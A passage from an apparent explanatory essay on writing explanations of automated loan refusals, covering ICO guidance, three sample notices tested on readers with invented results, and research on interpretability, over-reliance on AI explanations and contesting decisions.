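| Impact | Effects on the person and on society | Whether the refusal will appear on their credit file |

Each type of explanation has a process-based and an outcome-based form. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, and an outcome-based explanation covers a particular result. For the data type, the lender could describe how it checked its old loan records for mistakes (process) and tell the applicant that it counted one late payment against them (outcome).

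The fairness explanation is the hardest type to put in a letter honestly. The ICO thinks an organisation can build trust by proving that it treated someone no differently from others like them. But the lender chooses who counts as similar, and the applicant can't see the other files. A claim that the lender's system is fair gives the applicant nothing to check unless the lender has compared refusal rates across groups and can point to the figures.

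### The steps in order

The guidance sets out six tasks, which organisations may repeat or overlap:

1. Choose which types of explanation matter most for this kind of decision. The ICO expects rationale and responsibility to be among them in most cases. For a loan, the data type belongs there too, because applicants need to be able to spot a wrong entry.
2. Collect and prepare the data with the explanation in mind. If the lender doesn't record which agency supplied a late payment, nobody can put that in a letter later.
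3. Build a system that can supply the necessary information. A lender that uses an opaque model needs an additional explanation technique that represents the model's behaviour accurately.
4. Translate the result into everyday reasons. "Late payments: −15" could become "a late payment on your credit file took 15 points off your score".
5. Train the staff who use the system's results. They need to understand its limits, and to treat its output as a help to their judgment instead of a replacement for it.
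6. Build and present the explanation, taking account of what is at stake, how urgent the matter is and what the reader is likely to know.

The ICO's *Task 6* recommends presenting the explanation in layers. The letter contains the most important information, and the applicant can get the rest from a linked page or on request. This avoids tiring people with detail, but it also lets the lender decide what most people will never read. A lender could put the late payment in the second layer and claim to have disclosed it, though many applicants would never see it.

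The ICO also wants the letter to start a conversation, so people should be able to discuss the decision with a competent human. This fits the views of citizens' juries that the ICO helped to commission before writing the guidance. Most jurors thought that where a human would normally explain a decision, the explanation of an AI decision should be similar.

Some of the explanation can come before the decision. A lender that uses a simple formula could let people try out their figures before they apply, which might help some of them avoid a refusal.

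The guidance doesn't make testing a separate step. The ICO suggests speaking with customers "if possible" when choosing priorities, but the checklist for the last task doesn't include testing the finished explanation on readers. An organisation could complete all six tasks and still send letters that most people misunderstand.

### Three notices for one refusal

The shortest way to disclose everything about the lender's rule is to print it:

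> We have refused your application. We calculate every applicant's score as 30 + monthly income in hundreds of euros + 2 × years at the address − 15 × late payments. We approve applications that score 60 or more.

This formula notice is accurate, and someone comfortable with formulas could use it to plan another application. But it leaves out the applicant's own data. Suppose again that the late payment belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant, who has always paid on time, works out a score of 56, sees that this is below 60 and concludes that the lender got it right, so the formula has helped to hide the mistake.

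Like the CJEU, the draft British guidance warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

Other lenders go to the opposite extreme:

> We have refused your application because your credit profile is insufficient.

The lender could send this one-line notice, unchanged, to every applicant it refuses. Everyone can read it, and it is loosely true, but the applicant doesn't learn which facts the lender used, what to correct or whom to ask. A quick test for such notices is to swap the letters sent to two people whom the lender refused for different reasons. If both letters are still true after the swap, they don't explain the decisions.

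A fuller notice might read:

> We have refused your loan application. A computer made this decision, and no member of staff has reviewed it. You scored 41 points and needed 60. We used your income of 2,000 euros a month and your 3 years at your address, both from your application form. We also used 1 late payment, reported by the credit agency named at the end of this letter. Please check that these facts are right. Compared with people who narrowly qualified, your income lowered your score most, followed by your time at your address and then your late payment. You would have got the loan with no late payment, an income of 2,400 euros a month and the same address. Removing the late payment alone would not have been enough. If a fact is wrong or you disagree with the decision, please call or write to our review team by 31 January. They will look at your case again and can correct our records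 and approve the loan.

The full notice lets the applicant see the stranger's late payment, find out where it came from and contact someone who can act. It also shows them that a correction alone wouldn't get them the loan. If the late payment is genuine, the applicant can't remove it, so the lender should add the date the entry expires.

The letter also doesn't justify counting time at an address, and no single letter can show whether the lender refuses some groups more often than others. The order of the reasons may mislead people, because the late payment comes last even though it took 15 points off the score. The lender can find out whether it does by asking them.

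### Testing a notice on readers

Asking "did you understand this letter?" is a poor test, because people who have misunderstood it often don't know. It is better to give readers something to do:

- Restate the reasons. The reader puts the notice away and explains in their own words why the lender refused the loan. Doctors use the same method, called teach-back, to check that patients have understood their instructions.
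- Predict the result for a changed file. The reader hears that one or two facts are different and says whether the lender would now approve the loan.
- Find a planted error. The reader compares the notice with the applicant's papers, one of which contradicts it, and says what is wrong and whom to contact.

Suppose the lender recruits 90 people who have applied for credit before and gives each of them one of the three notices at random, so that 30 people read each notice. They also get the papers of an imaginary applicant, including records that show every payment arriving on time. For the second task, each reader judges four changed files:

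| Changed file | Score | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 56 | Refusal |
| No late payment, income of 2,500 euros | 61 | Approval |
| Late payment still there, income of 2,500 euros | 46 | Refusal |
| No late payment, income of 2,400 euros, just moved house | 54 | Refusal |

A reader passes this task only by getting all four right, which someone tossing a coin would do about once in 16 attempts. Before seeing any answers, the lender decides that a notice is good enough if at least 24 of its 30 readers pass each task. It also asks whether they trust the decision, but sets no pass mark for that. The invented results are:

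| Readers out of 30 who | Formula notice | One-line notice | Full notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the reasons | 13 | 0 | 27 |
| Predicted all four results | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Found the planted error | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Said they trusted the decision | 16 | 18 | 20 |

All three notices fail. The full notice does well on two tasks but falls short on prediction, where the formula does slightly better because readers who can do the sum can work out any case. Most readers who failed with the full notice thought a higher income would be enough even with the late payment still on file, because the late payment came last in the list of reasons. So the lender adds the sentence "The late payment took 15 points off your score." It tests the new version on 30 new people, and 25 predict all four results.

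Testing a notice on 30 readers is enough to expose a bad one, but not to prove that it is good. If only 70% of all applicants could do a task, a sample of 30 would still reach the pass mark about 16% of the time. A lender that sends thousands of these letters should test more people. It should also check results separately for older applicants and those reading in a second language, since a good average can hide a group that understands very little. The lender can use a language model as a test reader while drafting, but the model handles arithmetic more easily than many applicants do.

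### Understanding a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a similar prediction task, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparison, some people saw a model that used two facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Some could see how much money the model added for each fact, and the rest saw only its prediction. Everyone received the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

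People who could see inside the two-factor model were best at guessing what it would predict, and those who could see inside the eight-factor model were worst. Showing how a model worked therefore helped only when it used few factors. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports a smaller result consistent with the first finding, in which the simplest of the explanation methods compared worked best.

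The experiments also tested whether people noticed the models' mistakes. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see inside the model corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the model's numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who were warned that the apartment was unusual.

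These people had nothing to gain or lose from the apartments, and a refused applicant will probably check their own file more carefully. Still, the experiments are a reason to put the applicant's data near the top of a letter, before any calculation, and to ask the applicant to check that data. The full notice does this, while the formula notice is closer to the condition in which people overlooked the extra bathrooms.

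Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne ran a similar prediction test in 2022 with 127 volunteers and a simple AI system. People who read counterfactual explanations, which say what would have changed each decision, predicted new decisions better than people who got no explanation, but no better than people who read what had caused each decision. Volunteers found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more. A lender that asked customers which kind they preferred would therefore pick counterfactuals, but it would be wrong to conclude that customers understood them better.

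### Decisions that people and AI make together

A loan officer who reads the reasons behind a score needs to know when to overrule it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people judge this. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but only when the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good.

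The experiment had 1,626 participants, with around 100 completing each version. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words behind the AI's answer highlighted were right 88% of the time, which wasn't a significant difference. Explanations prepared by a person instead of a program didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

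The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer. This helped when the answer was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it hurt when the answer was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped people reject wrong answers, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were easy for a person to see. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less blindly, but their decisions weren't significantly more accurate.

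If the lender lists reasons beside the score, officers could agree with the score more often without getting better at catching its errors. A warning such as "few of our past borrowers were self-employed" may help them more than a longer explanation, though these experiments didn't test that.

This problem persists with language models. In 2025 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. They relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An officer who uses a language model to summarise applications should therefore be able to open the document behind each statement.

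In an experiment with 628 people, published in 2025, Zana Buçinca and colleagues told some participants why the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. These participants later made better decisions on their own than those who had read ordinary justifications, and their accuracy while using the AI didn't suffer. A letter could similarly address the applicant's likely first thought, for example that a steady job should have been enough.

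### Trust without understanding

In the 1978 photocopier experiment, a reason that conveyed no information was enough to get someone to the front of the queue. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019 with an app that recommended food. Their 30 participants got no explanation, a real one or an empty one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. The result isn't settled, because with only ten people in each group a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed, but it suggests that the lender's one-line notice might do well in a customer survey.

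Larger studies also find that people can feel confident without knowing more. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who saw language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models answered questions correctly. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when it came with the best human-prepared explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The group given explanations was not significantly more accurate.

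Most of these participants were using AI to do a task, which is different from having a computer refuse them a loan. A 2025 study by Timothée Schmude and colleagues came closer to the position of affected people. They interviewed people with little knowledge of AI about two systems, one that predicts job seekers' chances of employment and one that monitors health. Participants could ask any question and got spoken answers. They became more confident but had trouble judging how much they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to others. People who saw the systems as risky wanted to know why anyone had introduced them, which none of the three loan notices explains.

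More trust isn't always an improvement. If the lender has attributed a stranger's late payment to the applicant, a good explanation letter should make the applicant trust the decision less.

### Whether people object and win

Studies of how people react to decisions about them have mostly measured whether the decision seems fair. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments with imaginary cases such as loans and insurance. The style of the explanation affected how just the decision seemed mainly when people could compare several styles, but a real applicant sees only one. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about an imaginary loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made it seem fairer.

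It would be a mistake for a lender to leave out the human role because of this. Oversight matters to applicants because it can change the outcome, as when a successful appeal leads to a loan, and imaginary cases don't capture that effect.

Researchers have hardly measured successful objections, although the law gives people an explanation largely so that they can contest a decision. The nearest evidence is a study that the US Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in 2012, in which 1,001 people checked their own credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26% found an error that might have affected their credit score, about 21% got at least one report changed after disputing it, and about 13% had their score change. So people can find and correct real mistakes when someone goes through the file with them. But the study didn't compare different explanations, and most refused applicants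 have to read their letter alone.

A lender could fill this gap with its own letters. It could send refused applicants one of two notices at random, then carefully check a sample of files from each group for mistakes. It should compare the groups by the share of people with a mistake in their file who objected and got it corrected. The number of complaints alone would be misleading, because a confusing letter can produce very few. The lender should count changed decisions separately, since an applicant whose score is corrected to 56 would still be refused. It would also have to correct every mistake it found, whether or not the applicant had noticed it.
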